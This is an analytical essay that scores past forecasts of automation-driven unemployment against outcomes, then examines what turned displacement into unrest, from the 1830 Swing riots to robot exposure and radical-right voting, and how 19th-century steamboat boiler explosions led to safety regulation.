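People who think the alarms were foolish and people who think they were justified disagree first about what the forecasters predicted and whether it happened. Both sides usually cite a handful of quotations. A quotation can show that somebody was worried in 1964, but finding out whether that person was right takes more work.

### Scoring an old forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with the forecaster's own text, because later retellings tend to drop the conditions and the date. ITIF, for example, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment beside which the depression of the thirties would "seem a pleasant joke". The quotation doesn't include a date, but elsewhere in the same book Wiener guessed that the machines would need ten to twenty years to come into their own, which means by about 1970. About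 a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, while the highest annual unemployment rate between 1950 and 1970 was 6.8%, in 1958, so Wiener was wrong.

Other claims can't be scored because no outcome could have refuted them. John Snyder, whose company made automatic machinery, told the Senate in 1963 that it was "entirely possible" that part of society would be permanently unemployed. Optimists also made such claims. Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that events would refute both the revolutionaries' pessimism and the reactionaries' "in our own time", but he did not say what would count as a refutation.

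Assumptions are also easy to mistake for forecasts. A forecaster who assumes 3% unemployment to estimate how many typists the country will need has not predicted 3% unemployment. But somebody chose that assumption, and if it fails, the estimate of typists will still be wrong.

Neal Rosenthal, who ran the projections office at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), admits in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999) that there is no clear line between a good projection and a poor one. He was assessing his own agency's work, but he is frank about the pitfalls. If the BLS expects an occupation to grow from 100,000 people to 105,000 and it shrinks to 95,000, the projection is off by only 10.5%, yet it would have led a school-leaver to expect growth in a shrinking trade. A sensible check is whether the forecaster did better than a simple rule, such as extending the trend of the last few years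 in a straight line.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough for most people.

Keynes was right about income but wrong about hours. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that British output per person had reached just over five times its 1931 level by 2011, even though Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries. A British man's paid work, averaged over all 52 weeks so that holidays count, fell from 48.1 hours a week in 1931 to 35.4 in 2011. At that pace, men would reach fifteen hours around 2140. The forecast was for 2030, so it could still technically come true, but I don't see how.

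Keynes thought the economy would need less than fifteen hours of work a week from each person, but that people would share out the remaining work because they would be unhappy with nothing to do, as The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out. His contemporaries made similar estimates. The American educator Harold Rugg thought a working week of sixteen to twenty hours could support a minimum standard of living at least ten times that of 1929. Rugg was describing what machines would make possible, while Keynes predicted that people would choose more leisure, and mostly they chose more income instead.

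Crafts partly defends Keynes's prediction, which implied that a man's time away from paid work would rise by about 52%. The weekly figure rose by only 20%, but men now live much longer and spend much longer in retirement. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect about 169,000 waking hours outside paid work over his lifetime, and one in 2011 about 268,000, a rise of 58%. More than two-thirds of the extra hours come in retirement. Some of the rest went on housework, which men did more of as their wives took jobs, and leisure in the strict sense rose by about 42%. Crafts suggests that the working week stayed long partly because people have to save for a long retirement.

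Lifetime hours explain well where the time went, but they don't make Keynes's forecast correct, because it was about the working week. If his admirers can switch measures after the event, so can people who forecast mass unemployment. They could point out that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who are neither working nor looking for work has risen from about 3% in the early 1960s to around 11% now.

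### Two forecasts from the automation scare

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum. They argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines had begun a new era in which production needed "progressively less human labor", so society could no longer rely on jobs to distribute income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

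The memorandum gives no date or unemployment rate, so strictly it can't be scored. A looser test is whether the country needed less labour over any reasonable period afterwards. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969, and nonfarm payrolls grew from 58 million people in 1964 to 77 million in 1975, even though 1975 was the worst year for jobs since the Depression. The signers had some evidence for their forecast, but they assumed the whole economy would follow factories and mines. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress noted in 1966 that American factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War, and that coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954.

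Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, took a calmer view of jobs, but he wrote in a 1960 essay and again in a 1965 book that machines would be able, within about twenty years, to do "any work a man can do". By 1985 they couldn't. In the late 1950s, he and a colleague, Allen Newell, had also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion until 1997.

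Yet Simon expected full employment, on the same comparative-advantage argument that Mokyr and colleagues make today, and in 1966 he called automation a "bogeyman". His forecast about jobs was right, but he deserves little credit for it. He had predicted that people would keep their jobs alongside machines that could do everything, and that wasn't tested because nobody built such machines.

### The Commission's 1975, checked line by line

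The Commission that Congress set up during the same scare made the most detailed forecast of the period. It asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project 1975 employment by industry and by occupation, assuming 3% unemployment. The Bureau's payroll counts for 1975 allow a direct check of the industry projections.

| Employees, in thousands | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
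| Mining | 633 | 620 | 752 | −18% |
| Construction | 3,056 | 4,190 | 3,525 | +19% |
| Manufacturing | 17,259 | 19,740 | 18,323 | +8% |
| Transport and utilities | 3,947 | 4,425 | 4,542 | −3% |
| Trade | 12,132 | 16,150 | 17,060 | −5% |
| Finance and property | 2,964 | 3,725 | 4,165 | −11% |
| Services | 8,569 | 12,275 | 13,892 | −12% |
| Government | 9,595 | 14,750 | 14,686 | 0% |
| All employees outside farming | 58,156 | 75,875 | 76,945 | −1% |

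The total is very close, partly by luck. Unemployment in 1975 was 8.5%, nearly three times the assumed rate, which on its own would have left the projection far too high. But about two million more people than expected, mostly women, had joined the labour force, which offset much of the error. *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) reports a similar result for 1980, when the Bureau had set both labour force growth and unemployment too low and the two errors largely offset each other.

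The recession explains most of the overshoot in factories and building sites. In 1974 manufacturers had employed 20.1 million people, slightly more than the projection, and by 1979 they employed 21 million. The Bureau says it always meant the projection for a year around the target, not the target year itself. That is reasonable, though choosing the best of three years makes any forecast look more accurate. Even measured against 1975 alone, the projection was much closer than a simple rule would have been. If the Bureau had kept its projected total but assumed that factories would hold their 1964 share of jobs, its figure for factories would have been 4.2 million too high instead of 1.4 million.

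The forecast by type of work was just as good in outline. The figures below are shares of everyone in work.

| Share of people in work | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| (clerical workers alone) | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| Blue-collar | 36.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| (machine operatives alone) | 18.4% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| Service | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
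| Farm | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The Bureau got the direction of each of these changes right. Where it missed, it mostly underestimated the change. Operatives and farmers lost ground faster than it expected, and clerical work grew faster, which is odd given what people feared in the first decade of office computers.

The detail was much worse. As part of the same work the Bureau projected 162 separate occupations, of which it could later compare 76 with the outcome. The average error was 20.8%, and for occupations of fewer than 50,000 people it was 32.4%. A straight line through the trend of the 1960s would have missed by 26.2% on average, and would have been closer for about half of the occupations. Employment fell in 16 of the 76, and the Bureau had expected only five of those falls. It thought the country would have 61,000 plasterers, and there were about 26,000. It expected the number of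 telephone operators to grow from 355,000 in 1960 to 452,000, when in fact it slipped to 344,000. (This trade has a history of bad forecasts. Early in the century someone concluded from the telephone company's growth that it would end up employing nearly every woman in America.)

In most of these cases the Bureau knew about the machine. For instance, it expected faster knitting machinery but assumed that demand for knitwear would grow enough to keep the knitters employed. Demand grew even more than the Bureau expected, but the number of knitters still fell by over 40%.

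In its otherwise reassuring report, the Commission warned that if trends in the hiring of non-white workers did not improve, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be about two and a half times the national rate. Their actual rate that year was about 14%, or 1.6 times the national rate. That is better than the Commission feared, although the ratio falls in a deep recession partly because more white workers lose their jobs.

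The Commission's other statement was that if unemployment rose, public policy would be to blame, not technology. Unemployment did rise, and most economists blame the oil shock and the tight money that followed, so the Commission was probably right. But it deserves little credit because it had assigned the blame in advance, just as an alarmist would deserve none for writing in 1966 that machines would cause any future unemployment.

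### Leontief's twenty million and the panel of 1987

Wassily Leontief, who had mocked the Commission with his fable of the horses, later published his own estimates. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and the economist Faye Duchin used an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from every other and how many workers of each kind it needs per unit of output. They projected the American economy to 2000, first with the technology of 1980 and then with computers and robots spreading fast. To make the same goods, the automated economy would need over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and over 20 million fewer in 2000, about 12% of the total.

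Leontief and Duchin's figure of 20 million estimates only the displacement effect. It leaves out whatever people would buy with the money saved, so it was never a forecast of 20 million unemployed, though a newspaper reader might easily take it for one. American employment grew by more than 35 million between 1980 and 2000, and unemployment in 2000 was 4%. It is impossible to say whether the 20 million was right, because nobody can observe the frozen economy that Leontief and Duchin used for comparison.

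They expected clerical workers to fall from about 18% of the workforce in 1978 to about 11% in 2000 if automation spread quickly. The actual share in 2000 was about 14%, and some of that fall came from statisticians moving cashiers into another category. They were right about the occupation and the direction of change but overstated its size. That was still a good forecast for the mid-1980s. By comparison, BLS expected the number of secretaries, excluding legal and medical secretaries, to grow by 385,000 between 1988 and 2000. It fell by 59,000, partly because managers had started doing their own typing.

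Leontief's forecast without the model was less accurate. ITIF quotes him as saying in 1983 that over the next thirty to forty years automation would displace many people and create "massive problems of unemployment and dislocation". In 2023, forty years later, American unemployment was 3.6%.

By contrast, a 1987 panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, predicted in its *Findings* that technological change "will not produce significant increases in total unemployment", although some individuals would face painful and costly adjustments. The forecast had no deadline, but the annual unemployment rate never exceeded 7.5% over the next twenty years, and its peak, in 1992, followed an ordinary recession. The panel was right about total unemployment. It also reported that more than a million workers with at least three years in their jobs had lost them each year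 between 1979 and 1983, and that 20 to 30% of displaced workers lacked basic skills.

The panel's view of inequality has held up less well. It found that technology did not appear to be responsible for the widening gap between rich and poor households over the previous two decades. Many economists have since blamed computers for a good part of the widening gap in wages. In a 2022 paper, for example, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed more than half of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the panel's was about household income and the paper's was about wages. Economists also still argue about how much trade, weaker unions and low minimum wages contributed, but the panel's reassurance about employment was a poor guide to wages.

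### Forty-seven per cent

The robot scare of 2013–19 centred on Frey and Osborne's September 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in a Labor Department database that describes what each job involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they took 70 occupations they felt confident about and marked whether the equipment of the day, given enough data, could do all of each job's tasks. They then picked nine features from the database that measured what engineers still found hard to automate, such as dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for people. They trained a statistical program on those features and the 70 yes-or-no answers, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They counted occupations above 70% as high risk, and these held 47% of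 jobs.

The figure depends on the cutoff Frey and Osborne chose and on their educated guesses about 70 occupations. They said that the jobs it counts could be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many actually would be, a caveat newspapers often left out. So the figure is not the chance that a given job will vanish, or the share of jobs that will.

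Later researchers got much smaller numbers by looking at individual workers instead of whole occupations. A bookkeeper who spends half the day talking to clients, for example, is harder to replace than the job title suggests. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, used a survey of what people do at work and put 9% of American jobs at high risk. A 2018 OECD paper put the figure at 14% across 32 countries. These estimates share the main weakness of the original because they measure what a machine could do rather than what employers will pay for.

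The Bureau's surveys of employers show what happened over the following decade to five occupations that Frey and Osborne rated highly likely to be automated. The numbers are approximate.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Jobs in 2013 | Jobs in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 235,000 | 80,000 |
| Bank tellers | 98% | 520,000 | 350,000 |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
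| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |

The ranking had some value. Two OECD economists, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, used the OECD's own measure of risk to study 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by about 18% in low-risk jobs and about 6% in high-risk ones. Telling a trucker in 2013 to leave the trade would have been bad advice for at least the next ten years.

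Governments did very little in response. The European Parliament rejected a tax on robots in 2017, and South Korea reduced a tax break for firms that bought automated equipment.

### Who was wrong, and about what

The alarmed forecasters did clearly worse on total employment. Every one of them who gave a deadline missed it, while the Commission, the 1987 panel and the economist Simon all did well. But this test is easy to pass. Someone who knew nothing about machines could have predicted every January since 1811 that they would not cause lasting mass unemployment that year, and would have been right nearly every time.

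Keynes was an optimist, but his forecast was wrong for much the same reason as the pessimistic Triple Revolution memorandum. Both assumed that people would soon have about as much as they wanted. Keynes expected people to work shorter hours as a result, while the memorandum predicted that employers would lay them off permanently.

The reassuring forecasters have the worse record on particular occupations, at least in the official figures. Rosenthal reviewed four sets of detailed projections covering 1960 to 1995. The Bureau got the direction of an occupation wrong in 147 cases, and in 127 of those it had projected growth but the occupation shrank. Its projections for 1984–95 covered 500 occupations and showed only 39 declining. Rosenthal thought his colleagues had been reluctant to project declines, and said that the Bureau had since changed its methods. Its projections for 1996–2006 showed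 125 occupations declining. He found that the projections made in the mid-1980s were no more accurate than those of the late 1960s, despite better data and models. The National Academies panel had reached a similar view in 1987, and advised readers to be very sceptical of most forecasts about which occupations technology would affect.

The forecasters made different kinds of mistakes. Wiener and Simon expected machines to become capable far sooner than they did. Leontief and Duchin were right that clerical jobs would decline but overestimated how many would disappear. The Bureau forecast broad occupational groups well but did poorly on the small, shrinking trades where the harm occurred. Frey and Osborne may turn out to have misjudged the risk to some occupations. They gave software developers and writers about a 4% chance of automation, but firms now use AI heavily for both kinds of work.

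"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave a timeframe of "a decade or two", which runs to 2033, so its forecast can't be given a final score yet. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong however long people go on finding work.

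## What turns displacement into unrest

People who read this history differently also disagree about whether crowds smashed machines out of anger at them or only because the machines were within reach. The Luddite evidence supports both views. The Swing riots of 1830–32 offer a better test, because economists have compared thousands of English parishes with and without threshing machines.

### Captain Swing

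In winter, farm labourers threshed grain by hand, beating the crop with a jointed stick called a flail to separate the grain from its husks. This work brought in up to half of their winter earnings. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it spread slowly until prices fell after 1810. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, and a water-powered one ten times as much. Women and boys could help run the machines, so farmers no longer needed to pay men through the winter.

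The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, after a bad harvest and a wet summer. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher wages, drove out the overseers who ran poor relief, and attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. Farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented leader. The riots spread along the roads from village to village, peaked in November, and had mostly ended by the spring of 1831. Historians have counted about 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

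### What 9,674 parishes show

Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much threshing machines contributed to the riots in *Rage against the Machines*. No list of the machines exists, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm with a thresher was for sale or a manufacturer was listing his customers. They added the machines described in government surveys of farming, then matched the combined data to the riots in 9,674 parishes.

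Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no known threshing machine and 26.1% of parishes with at least one. The gap remained after adjusting for population density, the share of people working in farming, and distance from the first riot.

But only about one parish in twenty had a recorded thresher, so by the same figures roughly nine-tenths of the parishes that rioted had none on record. Either most riots had other causes or the records miss most of the machines. The records certainly miss many, because rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes and newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them.

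A simple comparison can mislead in other ways. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying a thresher, which would hide part of the machine's effect. Or a harsh farmer may have cut wages and bought a thresher in the same year, and the labourers may have rioted over the wages. The ideal experiment would assign threshers to parishes by lottery. An instrumental variable, which substitutes for the lottery, is something that made some parishes more likely than others to get a thresher but had no other influence on whether they rioted.

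Caprettini and Voth used clay soil to predict where farmers bought fewer threshing machines. The machines were profitable only for wheat, and most British clay held too much water to grow wheat well, so farmers on heavy clay grew less of it and had less use for a thresher. The averages below come from the lines Caprettini and Voth fitted to the data.

| Per 1,000 parishes | No heavy clay | All heavy clay | Difference |
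|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded threshers | 81 | 44 | 37 |
| Swing riots | 415 | 209 | 206 |

If clay affected riots only by keeping threshers away, the 37 extra machines caused the 206 extra riots, or 5.6 riots per machine. Adjusting for population and distance raises the estimate to 6.4.

That number can't be right for every parish, because multiplying it by all the recorded threshers gives about a quarter more riots than took place. The simpler method, without the clay, gives about 0.35 riots per machine, which would account for only 7% of the riots. Unrecorded machines distort both figures. The larger one also has a wide margin of error, though even its lower end would attribute well over half of the riots to machines. Caprettini and Voth also suggest that the clay method picks out the parishes that grew the most wheat, where losing winter threshing hurt most. Their evidence that machines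 caused riots is strong, but the share of riots that machines caused remains very uncertain.

The method assumes that clay soil affected unrest only through threshing machines. Some evidence supports this: parishes with more clay had about the same poor relief, mix of occupations and total area under grain as the others, and had been no more or less prone to arson and machine-breaking before the 1830s. The assumption is weakest on wheat, which needed many workers at harvest and few afterwards, so wheat-growing areas might have had more idle and angry men each winter even without the machines. Voth and Caprettini (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, the working-paper version of the study, calculated that other influences of this kind would have to explain about three-quarters of clay's effect before the result stopped being statistically significant.

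Threshing machines did take winter work away. In an 1834 survey, summer unemployment was the same with or without threshers, but in winter about two more workers in a hundred were out of work where the machines had spread. The published article gives winter unemployment as 7.6% in those places and 5.5% elsewhere, but these figures appear to be the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. The article's own table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%, and the working paper describes 5.5 points as the normal rise from summer to winter, to which threshers added 2.1. The effect seems small for the largest wave of unrest in English history, but the survey answers cover only about 600 parishes, and by 1834 rioters had already wrecked hundreds of machines.

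### Machines or migrants

Mokyr and colleagues, following the historian John Stevenson, argue that Irish migrants mattered as much as threshers. Caprettini and Voth can't rule this out because they had too little data on Irish immigration to control for it. If Irish harvesters went mainly to wheat-growing areas, soil would predict where migrants went as well as where threshers were used, and some of the effect that Caprettini and Voth attribute to threshers would be due to migrants.

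Other evidence supports the view that machines caused the unrest. Labourers attacked more than 500 threshers in five months. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) reports that an 1834 royal commission on the riots attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. The working paper also found that parishes with threshers had more riots in which nobody attacked a machine. A labourer who had lost his winter wages to a thresher might well burn a haystack, or turn on an Irishman who would work for less. So the target of a riot is weak evidence of its cause, and the two explanations may conflict less than they seem to.

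### Why some villages stayed quiet

Threshing machines were associated with fewer additional riots near manufacturing centres. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the 15 main centres. In the nearer half, each extra thresher went with only a third as many additional riots as in the farther half. Labourers in the nearer parishes could walk to a town to look for work more easily than those in remote parts of Wiltshire.

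Enclosure had the opposite effect. Over the previous decades, landowners had fenced off common land where labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Threshing machines were associated with many more riots in districts with more enclosure, presumably because a family without a cow had nothing to fall back on when the threshing work stopped. Caprettini and Voth call both findings only suggestive. These smaller groups contain too few parishes for their clay method, so they had to rely on the simple comparison, and they knew the extent of enclosure only by district.

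In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. Somebody will always throw a match, so we need to explain why the forest was dry. Threshing was the main winter job of the largest group of workers in most counties, and the machine took it away within about twenty years. American telephone operators, by contrast, were a small part of the workforce.

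Voth concludes that welfare matters, since people who lose their work to a machine will resist it less if they are compensated. English labourers had a form of welfare, but each parish had to support only its own poor, so a man who left home to look for work could lose his claim. Such relief may keep a family alive and still make unrest more likely, because it keeps the unemployed together in places that have lost their work.

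### What the riots achieved

The government sent in troops, and a special commission of judges passed 252 death sentences. Judges and ministers commuted most, but the state hanged 19 men and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Some farmers agreed to a minimum wage while the crowd was at the gate. The parliamentary inquiry largely blamed the poor relief system for the unrest, and the law that followed in 1834 made relief harsher.

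People who had taken no part in the riots gained more. At most 3% of the English population could vote at the time, and the Whig party wanted to extend the vote to men of moderate property. In March 1831 the Commons passed the Whigs' bill by 302 votes to 301. That margin was too narrow to force the bill through the Lords, so the prime minister called an election, which became a referendum on reform. On average, the Whigs and their Radical allies held 43% of a constituency's seats after the 1830 election and 57% after the 1831 election. Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Nearby riots explain about half of the rise on their most cautious estimate and all of it on others.

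Because riots might have broken out mostly in places already turning Whig, Aidt and Franck controlled for earlier election results and used travel time from Sevenoaks, where they place the first riot, as their own instrument. They also checked that the location of the riots did not predict the 1830 election result, which came before most of the riots. They argue that voters who had seen a barn burn a few miles away, months after a revolution in France, were afraid and thought a modest reform would be safer than none.

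Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence on how members voted in the division of March 1831, which was decided by one vote, and that rural unrest had none. The Swing riots therefore probably helped reform by influencing voters. The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate but did not give the labourers the vote.

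The riots may also have slowed the machines' spread. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that threshers never returned on anything like the old scale, and even Mokyr and colleagues accept that this was one of the few times political action held mechanisation back. The working paper estimates that between 1832 and 1853, parishes at an average distance from a riot, about 32 kilometres, adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than parishes where riots had occurred. In the ten years after the riots, the more distant parishes also had a third more inventors with patents.

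The published version doesn't contain this finding. It appeared in the working paper as revised at the start of October 2019, but not in the abstract or introduction of Caprettini and Voth (2019), a draft dated ten weeks later. Authors often cut results for length, so the omission doesn't show that the finding was wrong. But the count of machines after 1832 again comes from newspaper advertisements, and a farmer whose neighbour had lost a barn might have kept his thresher and stopped advertising it. The claim that the Swing riots slowed the spread of threshing machines is plausible, but it rests mostly on historians' judgement.

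### From riots to votes

Workers in rich democracies have rarely rioted over machines in the past century. If displacement still causes unrest, it should show up in elections.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is an unreliable measure of their exposure to robots, because a man who lost a factory job to a robot may now be a security guard. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex and education would probably have held in that region before robots arrived. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. Because a country's politics might affect how many robots its firms buy, they used the pace of installation in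 other countries as an instrument.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th percentile. Bocconi University, where all three authors work, points out that this is a large gap, since such parties averaged about 5% of the vote in the sample. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied unusually widely, the gap reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government. The result held after allowing for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status.

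An earlier study of 11 countries by Zhen Jie Im, Nonna Mayer, Bruno Palier and Jan Rovny also found that people in jobs at higher risk of automation leaned towards the radical right. They came mostly from the mainstream right, according to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work. So some of this shift happened within the right, among people who had never voted for the parties most in favour of redistribution.

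Both studies are weaker than the Swing study in that nobody knows which of these voters had a robot installed at their workplace. Anelli and colleagues infer exposure partly from education, age and sex, which also influence radical-right voting for other reasons, so their results depend heavily on how well they separated the effect of automation from those other influences. They treat automation as one cause among several. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of trade unions may partly explain why angry voters turned to the right, and that the team was collecting data to test this.

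### Blaming somebody else

Hardly any party offered the voters in these studies a platform against robots, and few of the voters seem to have had robots in mind. When the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Yet workers in that survey whose jobs computers could more easily take over were more likely to oppose immigration and trade agreements. This held even among people of the same party and education in industries with similar competition from imports.

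Politicians have reasons to encourage people to blame trade and immigration for jobs lost to automation. A tariff or a border wall is easy to explain, and foreigners are easier to campaign against than software, which most people like using. Gallego and Kurer (2022), reviewing research on automation and politics, warn that people who mistake the source of an economic problem are likely to support policies that don't address it. For example, a town may win a tariff that brings a new factory and still lose jobs because robots do the work.

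So far, better information hasn't corrected the mistake. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, told some participants in three studies that automation threatened far more jobs than trade or immigration, but their views on trade and immigration did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports that Americans worried about losing jobs to technology still like technology, and respond by favoring measures against outsiders that they hope will raise wages and protect jobs.

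These experiments last a few minutes and measure opinions, so they can't show what people would do after losing a job. But they weaken one objection to the Swing study. If people who are told plainly that machines are the threat still ask for limits on foreigners, then anger at Irish harvesters is what we would expect in villages where threshing machines had replaced winter work done by hand.

### What exposed workers ask for

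The evidence is mixed on whether workers at risk from machines want the government to compensate them, as economists often assume. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) summarises research in which people at risk tend to support income protection but not necessarily training or education. Similarly, in a 2022 experiment by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, telling people how easily machines could do their jobs raised support for redistribution but did little to make them plan to retrain (*Beliefs about Bots*, 2025).

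In Spain, by contrast, workers at higher risk from automation were more in favour of slowing it inside firms, but no more in favour of redistribution than other workers. *Stop tech?* draws on a panel surveyed in 2018 and 2021, which was asked about ordinary benefits as well as taxing technology firms, regulating technology at work and giving unions a say in which machines a company buys. Most Spanish workers thought new technology was good for their workplace, so those who wanted to slow it were a worried minority.

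The results may differ because the surveys offered different options. People asked only about benefits could express worry only by asking for more of them, while the Spanish survey also let people choose to slow automation. Country also matters, as does whether people have just learned about a risk from a researcher or have lived with it for years.

Early results on AI are modest. *What is Work For?* (2026) covers four countries and sorts workers by what they want from a job. In its British sample of 1,498 people, workers over 41 who valued work for its ties to the community and feared that AI would replace them were 0.18 of a standard deviation further left on economic questions. That is about the distance from the middle to the 43rd person in a line of 100 people ordered from left to right. Younger people who worked mainly for the money leaned slightly further left, at 0.22, whether or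 not they feared AI.

A shift of that size can decide a close election, but it is much milder than burning barns. Caprettini and Voth stress that the Swing riots followed a rapid loss of work concentrated in particular places. The robots of 1999–2015 arrived more gradually, in countries with unemployment insurance. The labourers of 1830 also knew which barn the threshing machine was in, while a clerk whose employer quietly stops hiring has no comparable target. The radical-right parties that have gained from automation don't treat AI as a threat to workers.

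## Alarms about danger and the rules they produced

Much of the fear of AI is that it will hurt people rather than take their jobs, so looms and threshing machines may be worse precedents than machines that exploded and inventions that people thought might do something even more dangerous.

Alarm after visible accidents is likely to change the law more than alarm about jobs does. An explosion has a date, a place and a list of the dead, and an engineer can often work out what burst. A lost job seldom has so clear a cause. Steamboats are a good place to start testing this hypothesis, because their boilers were the first machinery whose safety Congress regulated.

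### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on high-pressure engines, which were cheap and simple. Their boilers usually burst at or near a landing. The main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the paddle wheels did, but the crew kept the fires going while passengers boarded. The water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal, and the boiler burst. Crews knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water turned into hydrogen and exploded.

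By one estimate, boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In the standard account, the 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, the historian John Burke argued that the deaths, and pressure from scientists, wore down Americans' belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe.

Congress reacted to particular disasters. In 1824 the steamboat Aetna blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a House bill on boilers lapsed. In 1830 the Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers experimented for five years, blowing up some boilers in a quarry, and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. A bill of 1832 would have required inspections and a supply of water to the boilers while boats were stopped. These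 measures were close to the right ones, but the bill failed. Over the next few years explosions killed several members of Congress. In April 1838 the Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati, and Congress passed its first safety law that July.

The law was weak. An owner asked a federal judge to name an inspector and paid him $5 to approve the boiler, but the law didn't specify what the inspector should check. Owners could look for a more lenient inspector at another port. Otherwise Congress relied on the courts. Captains and engineers whose negligence killed someone faced a manslaughter charge, and the law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, reports only 18 prosecutions in ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and the government reduced or cancelled the penalty in six of those. Few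 victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

By 1848 inventors had patented more than 400 safety devices, but the Commissioner of Patents told the Senate that better devices would not solve the problem. He wanted engineers to be trained and licensed because a bad engineer kills a boatload of people at once, while a bad doctor kills patients one at a time.

Congress acted again in August 1852. According to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That seems too high for explosions alone, since the yearly data that economists later assembled imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger figure may include deaths on other waters or from fires and collisions.

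The new law put nine supervising inspectors in charge of local inspectors, who now drew a salary instead of living on owners' fees. Inspectors had to test every boiler each year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which reveals a weak boiler without an explosion. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke those licences. Boats needed a pump that worked while the boat was stopped at a landing, and a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. It had taken 28 years from the loss of the Aetna to get an effective rule.

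Economists have since measured the laws' effects. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860. The table groups these figures by period. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
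| 1825–30 | 34 | about 370 |
| 1831–38 | 92 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 72 | 28 |

On the roughly 1,200-mile trip from St Louis to New Orleans, the risk of dying in an explosion fell from about 1 in 3,400 in the 1830s to 1 in 30,000 in the 1850s.

Travel was becoming safer all the time as builders and engineers learned from experience and better pumps and gauges came into use, so the table makes the weak 1838 law look nearly as successful as the strict 1852 one. Langlois and colleagues tested whether each law changed the trend, allowing for how old and crowded the boats were. The 1838 law made no measurable difference. After the 1852 law, there were about two-thirds fewer explosions per mile than the earlier trend predicted. Over the next eight years there were 47 explosions, compared with the roughly 130 implied by the old trend.

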